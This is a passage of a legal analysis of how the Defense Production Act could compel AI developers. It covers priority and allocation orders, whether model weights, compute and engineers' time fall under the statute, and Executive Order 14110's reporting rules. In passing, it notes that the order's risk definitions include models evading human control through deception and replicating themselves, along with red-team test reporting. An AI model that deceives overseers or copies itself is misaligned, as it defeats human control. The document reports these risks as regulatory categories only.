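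The fourth ground lets a supplier reject an order from a buyer who makes the same item or performs the same service, unless the buyer is the U.S. government, so it would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon. It could matter when the order comes from a contractor. Google supplies the Pentagon and trains its own models, so a developer might try to reject a rated order from Google by arguing that Google can provide the service itself. That argument works only if the two companies' AI models count as the same service, and the rule does not define how similar they must be. The last ground covers orders that would make the supplier violate another Commerce Department order under the Act or a related law.

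#### What Commerce can override

The phrase "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" is the government's best answer to all of this. If Anthropic had rejected an order because it did not sell what the Pentagon wanted, Commerce could have directed it to accept the order. The phrase also suggests that Commerce thinks it may sometimes require a company to supply something outside its normal business, since Commerce would otherwise have little reason to reserve the power to override that ground for rejection.

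But a regulation cannot give the government more power than Congress did. A direction from Commerce would remove the developer's easiest defense, which is an exemption that Commerce itself created. The government would still have to show that section 4511(a) lets the president force a company to supply a new product.

The default rule is still useful evidence for a developer. Commerce runs the priority system under rules that date from 1984, which it designed for suppliers who receive orders for things they already sell, on terms they already offer. A court asked to read the statute more broadly might wonder why Commerce had made such orders the normal case.

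### Making room for the order

After accepting a rated order, the supplier must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. It has to delay other customers' orders only if it cannot meet the date any other way. In that case, it may even have to divert another customer's finished goods that are waiting to ship. The Department of Energy's order *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) describes a rating as binding on the supplier even if existing unrated customers suffer.

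In a hypothetical case, a developer has enough computing capacity to serve 1,000 units of model use in July. It has sold 900 units to ordinary customers, leaving 100 idle. The Pentagon then places a DO order for 300 units in July. The developer uses the 100 idle units first and takes the other 200 from its existing customers, who are left with 700.

Now a DX order arrives for the same month. If it is for 400 units, the developer can fill both rated orders by taking another 400 units from its unrated customers. The DX order displaces part of the DO order only if it is for more than 700 units. If it is for 800, the unrated customers get nothing, and the Pentagon receives 200 of the 300 units it ordered under the DO rating.

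| Situation in July | DX order | DO order | Unrated customers | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rated order | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| DO order for 300 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| DX order for 400 follows | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| DX order for 800 follows instead | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case the developer must immediately tell the buyer with the DO order about the shortfall, explain it and give a new date. If the second order had been another DO order for 800 units, the developer would have had to reject it for July and offer the earliest date it could manage, because filling it in July would have cut into the first order.

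If a supplier accepts two orders of equal rank and later finds that they conflict, the one due first takes precedence. If both are due on the same day, the one that arrived first does. A supplier that still cannot resolve the conflict should ask Commerce for "special priorities assistance," which can include help finding other suppliers. The rules do not specify which unrated customers should lose out, so the developer in the example could take the 200 units evenly from all of them or entirely from one.

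#### Passing the rating on

The developer might avoid cutting anyone off by renting more capacity. If it needs outside resources to fill a rated order, it must place orders with its suppliers under the same rating, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. The eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* gives the example of a company that receives a DO-A3 order for a navigation system and must use a DO-A3 rating to buy the semiconductors.

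For Anthropic, this would mean placing rated orders with Amazon and Google for computing capacity. Those companies would have to fill Anthropic's orders before unrated ones, including any from other AI developers. A rated order for one company's model could therefore take computing capacity from a competitor that had no dealings with the Pentagon.

A supplier needs specific permission to use a rating to expand its plant or buy production equipment. A developer therefore probably could not use the Pentagon's order to get chips for a new data center ahead of other customers without first getting permission from Commerce or the Pentagon. Small purchases do not need a rating if the supplier can get delivery in time without one. The rules, like the statute, exclude employment contracts, so the developer could not use a rating to hire engineers.

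### Allocation orders

The allocation power has its own rules, set out in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* as of July 2026. Commerce can issue three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not received. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, such as ending production of an item or diverting a service from one purpose to another. An allotment sets the maximum amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a particular use.

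The developer in the example might receive a set-aside requiring it to keep 200 units free through December, or a directive to move capacity from consumer chatbots to military analysis. An allotment might limit a particular defense program to 300 units.

Commerce's rules restrict allocation orders more than the statute does. The statute does not require a shortage, but the rules allow an allocation order only if priority orders cannot secure enough supply, or if relying on them would disrupt the economy severely and for a long time. Commerce must also spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Before issuing an order, it must prepare a plan covering the objective, the quantities, the duration and the likely effect on civilians. A Commerce official must sign the order, which must have start and end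 dates.

An allocation order aimed at Anthropic alone would have fitted these rules badly, since nobody suggested that the country was short of Claude.

If Commerce did issue an allocation order, the company would have less room to resist than under a priority order. The allocation rules do not include the five grounds for rejection, and a company that cannot fully comply must explain why and comply as far as it can. But the rule against discrimination compares a company's terms with the ones it used before the order arrived, which suggests that Commerce expected suppliers to keep their usual terms. The government could cite the directive to divert a service "from one purpose to another" in reply, although diverting computing capacity to a new purpose differs from forcing its owner to permit that purpose.

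Before the government can control the general distribution of a material to civilians, the commerce secretary must also make the findings in section 4511(b) and the president must approve them. The statute leaves a gap for services, which the 2012 order seems to close, at least for the executive branch, by applying the requirement to "any material (including applicable services)." A president could reopen the gap by amending the order.

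#### Allocation comes back into use

The allocation power is less neglected than it was when Baker wrote in 2021. In July 2025 Trump found that certain copper materials were scarce, critical and essential to the national defense and authorized Commerce to require domestic sales, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers DPAS.

In a clearer case a year later, Trump made a similar finding on July 30, 2026, about minerals recovered from waste. On August 6 the bureau published a directive banning exports of tungsten scrap and "black mass," the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries, without its permission. The ban took effect on August 27 and lasts a year unless the bureau extends it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

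The bureau needed only a week because it skipped the usual public comment period, using a provision of the Act for "urgent and compelling circumstances," as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, explains. If Commerce can write binding allocation rules that quickly, it might also be able to relax the restrictions it has placed on itself, so they may not last through a serious confrontation with a developer.

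The scrap order, though, is limited precedent for compelling an AI developer. It applied to everyone who held certain materials and restricted where they could send them. It did not require anyone to make a new product or let a customer use an existing one in a new way.

### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Willfully violating Title I or the DPAS rules is a crime under section 103 of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4513. The Act's maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to an older version of the rules in Chan Robles' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply.

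A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the threat of prison matters to the executives who decide whether to refuse an order. An injunction would probably worry the company most, because defying a court carries separate penalties.

The word "willfully" partly protects a company that misunderstands its obligations. If Commerce decides that a violation was inadvertent, it can tell the company in writing how to correct it. If the company then fails to correct it, the government may treat the violation as willful, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020). A developer that rejects an order on one of the listed grounds, within the deadline and with written reasons, is in a much better position than one that ignores it. If Commerce then directs the developer to accept the order, it has to comply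 or risk prosecution, even if it is challenging the order in court.

The Act protects a company that complies from liability to its other customers. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is "liable for damages or penalties for any act or failure to act" that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act. In the example, the customers who lost 200 units in July could not win damages from the developer for breach of contract, so they would bear the cost of the Pentagon's priority.

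The protection covers only what results from compliance. If the developer took 350 units from its customers to fill an order that required 200, it would not be protected for the other 150. But the wording is not limited to late deliveries. If a developer were forced to supply a model for a use it considered unsafe and the model injured someone, the developer might argue that section 4557 protects it because the harm resulted at least indirectly from obeying the order.

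## Whether models, computing and engineering work are materials, services or facilities

The allocation power and the Commerce Department's rules both apply to "materials, services, and facilities," so they cover an AI developer's models, computing capacity and staff only if those fall within these terms. Congress defined the terms in Title VII, at 50 U.S.C. 4552, without mentioning software, data or AI, but the definitions are broad enough to cover most of what a developer sells. They are a poor fit for a copy of the model weights, which the government might want most.

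Even if Title I covers AI, a particular demand on an AI company may be unlawful, as Rozenshtein argues. Gasoline, for example, is plainly a material, but section 105 of the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) bars the president from rationing it among classes of end users unless Congress approves.

### Where the three words matter

The priority power does not depend on whether a contract is for materials, services or facilities. Clause (1) of section 4511(a) covers "contracts or orders" for anything, except contracts of employment. In subsection (c), which deals with energy, Congress limited priority to contracts "relating to" materials, equipment and services. It put no such limit in clause (1), so the Pentagon could argue that any contract for Claude qualifies.

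Clause (2), by contrast, lets the president allocate only materials, services and facilities. These categories also matter for priority orders in practice, because Obama's 2012 order uses them to divide the president's authority among departments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) limits the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) to "industrial resources." In these rules, the term means the materials, services and facilities under Commerce's jurisdiction, according to the *Calendar Year 2019 Report to Congress* (2020) by the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency body that coordinates the use of Title I. If model weights were none of the three, Commerce's rules would give the Pentagon no basis for a rated order for them. The president would have to use clause (1) himself or delegate it in new terms.

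### The definitions

In the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, "materials" covers supplies in the ordinary sense, from minerals and metals to components, "products, and items of supply." It also covers "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" those supplies, such as the manual for a radar set or a technician's help installing it.

"Services" is much wider. It includes "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" any of the following:

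- the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item
- the construction of facilities
- civilian transportation
- "other national defense programs and activities"

Congress had no definition of services in the Act until 1992, and it added the last two items in 2009.

"Facilities" includes buildings, structures and other improvements to land, along with services relating to their use. Congress excluded farms, places of worship and private homes.

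The statute's definition of services relies on two further terms. "Industrial resources" are the materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment needed for "an efficient and modern national defense industrial base." A "critical technology item" is a material "directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology," and critical technologies include any technology the president designates as essential to the national defense.

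AI probably does not have that status. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, note that "Next-generation AI" appears on a 2022 list of critical and emerging technologies from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body. But the list covers technologies that are "potentially significant" to national security, which is a lower standard than "essential." One of the council's subcommittees issued the list, so it is not a presidential designation under the Act. Before 2009, a technology could also qualify by appearing in certain plans that other laws required. Congress removed that route, so a presidential designation is now the clearest way to qualify. Hegseth reportedly spoke of designating Anthropic as essential, but this definition concerns technologies and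 gives no power to designate a company.

The definition of "national defense" limits the purposes an order may serve. It covers "programs for military and energy production or construction," homeland security, space, stockpiling, military aid to other countries, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity." Using Claude to analyze intelligence is not literally military production, so the Pentagon might have to rely on the words about related activity. Homeland security includes preventing terrorist attacks in the United States, which could cover some domestic surveillance. Bullock and colleagues rely on the breadth of this definition to conclude that the text of Title I could support many actions on AI. That breadth helps show that an order for AI can serve a permitted purpose, but not that a model is a material or a service.

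The Act uses "includes" to define materials, services and facilities, but "means" to define national defense, industrial resources and critical technology items. Courts normally treat a list after "includes" as open, so the government can argue that something not listed is still a material, service or facility.

A developer could reply that Congress has amended these definitions five times since 1990 and never added software or data. The closest it came was in defining critical infrastructure, which covers systems "whether physical or cyber-based." The developer could argue that Congress was therefore aware of computer systems and could have included them in what the president may allocate. This argument is fairly weak, because Congress uses general words like "products" so that it does not have to name every invention, and the definitions do not name GPS receivers either.

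Baker thinks the Act was drafted "with steel and tanks in mind" but applies to AI, because Congress has since extended it to critical infrastructure and critical technologies. But Baker's main examples of how Title I could apply are chips and cloud computing, and Bullock and colleagues also concentrate on computing hardware. Neither work examines whether a trained model meets the Act's definitions, so there is better support for covering computing than for covering the model itself.

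### Six things the government might demand

| Demand | Best-fitting word | Strongest objection | How firm the fit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Services | "Effort" suggests human work, but software produces the answers | Firm |
| A copy of the weights | Materials, as a "product" | Weights are information, which Congress mentioned only as an accessory to other supplies | Uncertain |
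| Data-center capacity | Facilities | Developers rent much of their capacity, so the order should go to the owner | Very firm |
| Chips | Materials, as "components" or "products" | Taking chips already in use would resemble requisition | Very firm for new chips |
| Engineers' time | Services | Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power | Firm against a company, weak against its employees |
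| Training records | Materials, as "technical information" | Congress created a separate power to demand records | Weak |

#### Access to a hosted model

A developer might argue that only people make an "effort," and that a program produces the answers a customer pays for. But the same definition covers moving people and property by civilian transportation, and an airline provides a service even though an aircraft carries the passengers. Running a hosted model also takes staff to keep the servers working and fix faults.

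If the Pentagon uses the model for a defense program, the last item in the definition of services covers providing access to it, so the president does not first have to designate AI as a critical technology. Treating access as a service could also free him from the limit on controlling civilian distribution, because that limit mentions only materials.

#### Data centers and chips

A data center is a building, and renting out its computing capacity is a service relating to its use, so "facilities" covers both.

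Chips are an even easier case. Bullock and colleagues report a suggestion that the government could make semiconductor companies fill its orders before those of private buyers. Such an order is close to what Congress had in mind in 1950. The order might still achieve little if the factory is abroad, since American companies depend on chip suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. Chips already running in a developer's servers are different, because the developer is using them and has not offered them for sale. Taking them would resemble requisitioning, a power that Congress let lapse.

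Data centers and chips fit the definitions best, but they would have been the least useful to the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon could not have run a model whose weights it did not have, even with all the servers that Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google.

#### Weights as a product or as information

The government would start by arguing that a model is a "product" in the ordinary sense of the word. A developer builds a model, gives it a version number and charges for it, and people in the industry call it a product. Congress did not limit "products" to physical things. "Items of supply" also seems to fit, because when Anthropic delivers a finished Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it is supplying the model much as any software vendor supplies software.

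A developer would argue that "product" should be read in light of the words around it, as courts often read general terms, and that those words include minerals, metals, commodities and components. The second half of the definition helps the developer even more. It covers technical information that is ancillary to the use of other supplies, and Congress would have had little need to mention such information if information could be a product in its own right. Model weights are not ancillary to anything else the customer is buying.

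The government could respond that "ancillary" applies only to "services," so that all technical information counts as a material. The grammar allows this, but it would make every engineering textbook and trade secret a material. The government could also argue that weights are ancillary to the chips they run on, much as a manual is ancillary to a machine. That seems backward, since the developer rents the chips to run the model.

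The definition of "defense contractor" supports arguments on both sides. It covers anyone who contracts "to furnish materials, industrial resources, or a critical technology" to the United States. By listing critical technology next to materials, Congress suggested that a technology is not a material, and section 4511(a) does not let the president allocate technologies. But the definition shows that Congress expected companies to sell technology to the government under contract, and clause (1) covers contracts of every kind.

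Weights are also a strange thing to allocate, because supplying one customer does not leave less for others, as it would with copper. A developer that gives the Pentagon a copy of its weights keeps the original and can serve every other customer as before. However, the computing capacity needed to run the model can run short.

The government's case is therefore much stronger for a model that the developer already delivers to customers as a file. A court would probably accept that such a model is a product. If a model has never left the developer's control, the developer could argue that it sells a service and has never supplied the weights to anyone. Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the government but serves its commercial models from data centers.

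#### Training as "development"

The definition of services includes effort needed for "development," and developers make models by training them. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could use the word "development" to defend an order to retrain Claude, by calling the retrained model a critical technology item.

That argument requires two doubtful steps. AI has to be a critical technology, which probably requires a presidential designation. Even with that designation, model weights also have to be materials, because Congress defined a critical technology item as a kind of material.

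The government could more easily describe the model as an industrial resource, a term that includes services and processes as well as materials. It would then have to show that the defense industrial base needs the model. Congress defined the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, materials or services for national defense, and Anthropic itself fits that definition.

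The simplest argument is that training a model for the Pentagon is effort needed for a national defense program. A developer could object that reading this catch-all item so broadly makes the other three nearly redundant. But Congress added the item in 2009 to a definition that already covered development and construction, which suggests that it wanted the definition to cover more.

Training therefore probably counts as a service, which the president can prioritize or allocate. But that doesn't settle the harder question of whether he can order an unwilling company to retrain a model.

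#### Engineers' time

The work of Anthropic's engineers is a service when the company sells it, so the exclusion for employment contracts does not bar an order to the company that requires the engineers' time.

The exclusion also protects some workers better than others. Congress defined "person" to include an individual, so a rated order can go to someone who works alone. A freelance security researcher or a consultant who tests models for dangerous behavior has a contract to supply services, and probably no contract of employment. On a literal reading, the government could require that researcher to put the government's work first, while a salaried colleague doing the same work could refuse. A court might be reluctant to treat the two so differently, especially if the order covered all of the researcher's working time.

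Universities also employ many AI researchers. Baker points out that Commerce's rules explicitly include academic institutions in one definition of "person" and omit them from another. Baker thinks the Act's broad definition should prevail, but a university might still go to court, particularly if an order interfered with academic freedom.

Other parts of the Act suggest that Congress expected the government to recruit experts. Section 703 lets agencies hire outside the civil service rules, and section 710 provides for a reserve of executives who volunteer to serve in emergencies. These powers are of limited use in hiring AI experts. Baker calculated that section 703 allowed a salary of at most $207,000 in 2019, while a new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company. This gap explains why an official might prefer to send an order to the developer, but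 it is not evidence that Title I lets the government conscript the developer's staff.

Congress listed "skilled labor, and professional and technical personnel" separately from materials in its declaration of policy, where it told agencies to assess the country's production sources, but it did not mention labor or personnel in section 4511(a). This difference is some reason to read "services" in the allocation clause as work that businesses sell. That reading would protect employees even though the clause has no exclusion for them.

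#### Training records

If a model counts as a material, so do some of the records that come with it. When a developer delivers weights to the Pentagon, the instructions for running them and the record of known limits on their reliability are technical information ancillary to their use.

Records of how the model was trained are harder to include, because a customer can use a model without knowing what data went into it. Title VII also gives the government a separate power to demand records, which Congress would have needed less if the government could obtain them through an allocation order.

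### Priority ratings for software and IT services

Official records partly support Rozenshtein's statement that the government already uses priority ratings for software and IT services. According to the Defense Production Act Committee, the Census Bureau placed seven rated contracts in fiscal year 2019, worth about $14 million in total, for 2020 census equipment such as servers and network drives. During 2019, FEMA also used rated orders for "information technology needs" in disaster response.

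Civilian agencies rate far fewer orders than the Pentagon. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, rated 125 contracts and 267 orders in 2019. About 60 percent were for disaster needs, which include food, shelter, communications and IT. The committee does not list the IT orders separately or mention software. Servers and network drives are physical goods, so they clearly fit "materials".

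GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025), a government audit of how agencies use the Act, says the ratings cover "goods or services", but its examples are military aircraft and ships. The rated orders for the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center may well have included software, but Baker does not say what the bureau bought.

Agencies also choose not to rate some purchases that the Act would cover. NASA generally does not consider a rating for products that are plentiful on the commercial market, or for items it will use mainly for administration. An agency with the same policy would have little reason to rate a chatbot subscription for office work.

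These records show that officials regard computing equipment and IT support as ordinary subjects for a rated order, which makes it difficult to argue that Title I covers only heavy industry. They are much weaker evidence about model weights, because a supplier of servers or office software is selling something it already offers to the public.

### Limits that apply even if the Act covers AI

The Act limits what the government can demand, whether an order covers materials, services or facilities. Section 104 bars wage and price controls without a joint resolution of Congress. Baker adds that nothing in the Act requires a company to accept a contract at anything other than fair market value, although it is unclear how to set that value in an emergency. So even if access to Claude is a service, the Pentagon probably could not demand it at a token price.

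Section 104 also bars the government from using Title I to make a private company assist in any way with "chemical or biological warfare capabilities" unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he has designated, authorizes it. An ordinary contracting officer could not impose that work on an AI developer through a rated order.

Congress wrote no similar rule for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The government could argue that Congress considered which military work needed special protection and chose only chemical and biological warfare. Anthropic could answer that a rule about who must approve one kind of order does not authorize every other kind.

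Bullock and colleagues describe how the government could use Title I to allocate chips only to AI companies that meet licensing requirements written by the Commerce Department. They call this use "unprecedentedly aggressive" and think it unlikely. Coverage is easy to show because chips are materials, and the president may attach conditions to an allocation. Legality is harder to show because, unlike the dealer in the Supreme Court's 1944 fuel oil case, a company that fails a safety test has not disrupted the distribution of what the government is allocating.

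## The power to demand information and its use on AI companies

Title VII gives the president a separate power to demand information, at 50 U.S.C. 4555. Lawyers often call it section 705, its number in the original Act. The government can use it to ask a developer about a model without first deciding whether the model is a material or a service. The Biden administration used this power on AI companies in January 2024. Many Republicans and technology groups objected that the administration was regulating AI under a law about production.

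### What the government may demand

Section 4555 lets the president obtain information, require reports and recordkeeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property." The president can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," so the request can be a questionnaire, a standing rule or an order to testify.

The power to demand information applies to "any person," so it covers a company even if it has no government contract and makes nothing for the military. The Title I power to make companies accept contracts or orders is narrower, because it applies only to firms capable of doing the work.

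To demand information, the president must consider it "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act, or the rules and orders under it, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The Commerce Department could, for example, inspect a supplier's schedule to check that the supplier had put a rated order first. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can meet defense needs. Because Congress wrote "includes," such studies are only one of the permitted purposes.

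Congress also requires that, before officials use the power, a competent authority define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and officials make sure that no agency already has adequate data. These conditions discourage speculative inquiries, but the executive branch writes the regulations that apply them and defines the scope of each inquiry. Section 4555 does not require an emergency or a shortage.

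A company that willfully refuses to comply can face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison for those responsible, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Anyone who receives a subpoena has the right to a lawyer and to make a record of their own testimony.

If a company requests confidential treatment for the information it provides, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer.

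It is less clear whether Commerce may pass a developer's answers to the Pentagon. Until 1992, a paragraph in the section barred officials from disclosing records from the Korean War price-control office "either to the public or to another Federal agency," with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The remaining clause does not mention other agencies. A developer in a dispute like Anthropic's could argue that "disclosed" includes sharing with other agencies, but Congress was more explicit when it wanted to prevent such sharing.

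Section 4555 lets the government demand information or inspect property only to administer the Act or study the industrial base. Someone might argue that this covers model weights, since weights are information and the servers holding them are property. Even so, a right to inspect the weights would not include a right to run the model in military operations, which serves neither purpose.

### An ordinary survey

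Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses section 4555 to survey industries. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies request the surveys. Most cover employment, supply chains, finances, production, research and investment, as Commerce explained in the Federal Register (2024).

On November 16, 2026, the bureau and the Pentagon began a survey of about 500 entities involved in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. They cited section 705 as their authority, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The military wants to print spare parts near where it needs them, including parts that no one makes anymore. But a manufacturer has to qualify the raw material, machine, software and finished shape together, which can take years of testing.

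The survey covers companies' capital spending, how heavily they use their machines, where they get powder and other feedstock, and how they integrate software. Individual answers are confidential and exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The two departments will use the combined results to shape procurement policy, investments and common qualification standards for the military services.

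This survey of 3D printing is lawful whether or not anyone believes the industry is in crisis. It covers quality as well as quantity because the military has little use for a printed part that nobody can certify. Both points matter in the argument over AI.

### What Biden ordered AI companies to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and secure AI, on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2(a), he invoked the Defense Production Act and told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing the most capable models and from owners of very large computing clusters.

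For developers, the duty covered "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, work across many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model that could easily be modified to perform well at these tasks also counted, even if its developer had added safeguards.

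According to the order's official text on govinfo, companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any current or planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated threats
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

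Biden asked who held the weights and how they protected them, but did not ask for the weights themselves.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself.

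Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, but Biden based that directive on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

#### How large a model had to be

The order set thresholds that applied until Commerce could write its own. A model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

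Engineers estimate the computation for training a language model by multiplying three numbers: the parameters, the tokens (the small pieces of text it trains on), and six. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters and 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens, the estimate is:

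6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is 20 percent over the threshold, so the developer would have to report. If it trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A biological model with 20 billion parameters and one trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just enough to be covered.

A cluster at the order's threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, could finish the trillion-parameter example in about 14 days (1.2 million seconds). Real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites a maximum of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold.

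These thresholds were high. Nearly a year later, Commerce wrote that the 10^26 figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," so the early reports on language models would mostly have been about what companies planned to build.

### From the first survey to the revocation

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to a set of categories for safety tests, but that the tests did not yet have a common standard.

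The survey went out once, but Biden had ordered continuing reports. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore proposed a rule that would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau if it is doing, or plans within six months to do, a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it is acquiring or building a large enough cluster. In its April 15 notice, for example, it lists plans through October 15.
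2. The bureau sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If the bureau needs clarification, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for longer.
4. A company with nothing more to report confirms this each quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop until its plans change.

The proposal covered individual citizens and permanent residents as well as companies, but very few could afford a training run that large. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. That is a small burden for companies of this size, so the serious objections were about secrecy and legal authority.

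The bureau also changed the definition of a large cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring the machines to be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a fast cluster between two sites. It told companies to measure computing power without "sparsity," a shortcut that lets chips skip some calculations. Nvidia's figure for the H100 includes sparsity. Without it, the chip's computing power is about half as high, so a cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to count as large, instead of 50,500. The bureau would use a separate survey for models trained on biological data.

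The public had until October 11 to comment on the proposed rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies based on a copy from November 2024, notes that the rule had not taken effect. Commerce never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to an editorial note to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile. AI companies therefore answered a mandatory survey but never had to file the quarterly reports.

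Commerce kept its power to collect the information when Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed it to do so. Commerce had based its proposal on section 4555 and the delegation in Obama's 2012 order, as well as on Biden's order. It could use the first two to send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, as long as the statute remained in force.

### The dispute over whether this was regulation

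Opposition began soon after Biden signed the order. In December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called his use of the Act inconsistent and concerning. She complained that he had used it for AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). By late January 2024, technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined Republican lawmakers in trying to block the reporting requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The administration replied that the national security threat from AI justified using the Act.

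In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states raised the legal objection in a letter to the Commerce Department, writing that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the letter at a House hearing on March 21 (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, called Biden's use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal."

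Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and another witness at that hearing, gave the most detailed version of the argument. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the government usually uses section 705 for industrial-base assessments, which show it where to spend Title III money to expand production. He said Biden's order did not expand AI production and might discourage it by putting new burdens on the largest models.

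Some of the objections are weak as readings of section 4555. Mace and Chilson both argued that the Act is for emergencies and that AI is not one, or at least not a temporary one. But Congress did not limit the power to gather information to emergencies, and the government uses it for routine subjects such as the certification of printed parts. Chilson also complained that companies with no government contract might have to hand over confidential documents, but the section's phrase "any person" plainly includes them.

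The order's thresholds excluded nearly all developers, so Mace overstated its reach when she said it applied to those who were "even considering developing new AI systems."

#### Commerce's reply

The order cited the Act only in general terms, so Chilson had to guess that it relied on section 705. Commerce confirmed this in its September 2024 proposal, where it also gave its fullest answer to the claim that it was regulating AI rather than studying an industry.

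Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that military suppliers, including makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software, already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. It reasoned that the government therefore has to know how many American companies can build such models, what they are building, and whether to stimulate more development. These are ordinary questions about industrial capacity, and they fit well with the sentence Congress added in 2003.

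Commerce then argued that safety affects supply. A model that behaves unpredictably is unsuitable for equipment whose failure could kill someone, and a model that an enemy can disable or manipulate is not dependable. Test results and security measures would therefore show which models the defense industry could use. This argument is also reasonable, since a study of the steel industry would be of little use to the Pentagon if it measured output but not quality.

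The reply is less convincing about misuse. Commerce wanted to know whether a model could help terrorists or foreign adversaries make weapons, so that it could prepare the defense industry and counter the danger. That information, though valuable, is mainly about what outsiders might do with a model, while the 2003 sentence is about what American industry can supply. The government could point out that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which Biden's order mentioned. It would still have to explain how the reports helped it study the industrial base or administer some other part of the Act.

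The administration's public statements also made the information demands harder to defend as a study. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar," which is how a regulator would talk about a product standard. In a September press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) gave national defense reasons for the proposed rule but also described it as "safeguarding against potential abuses."

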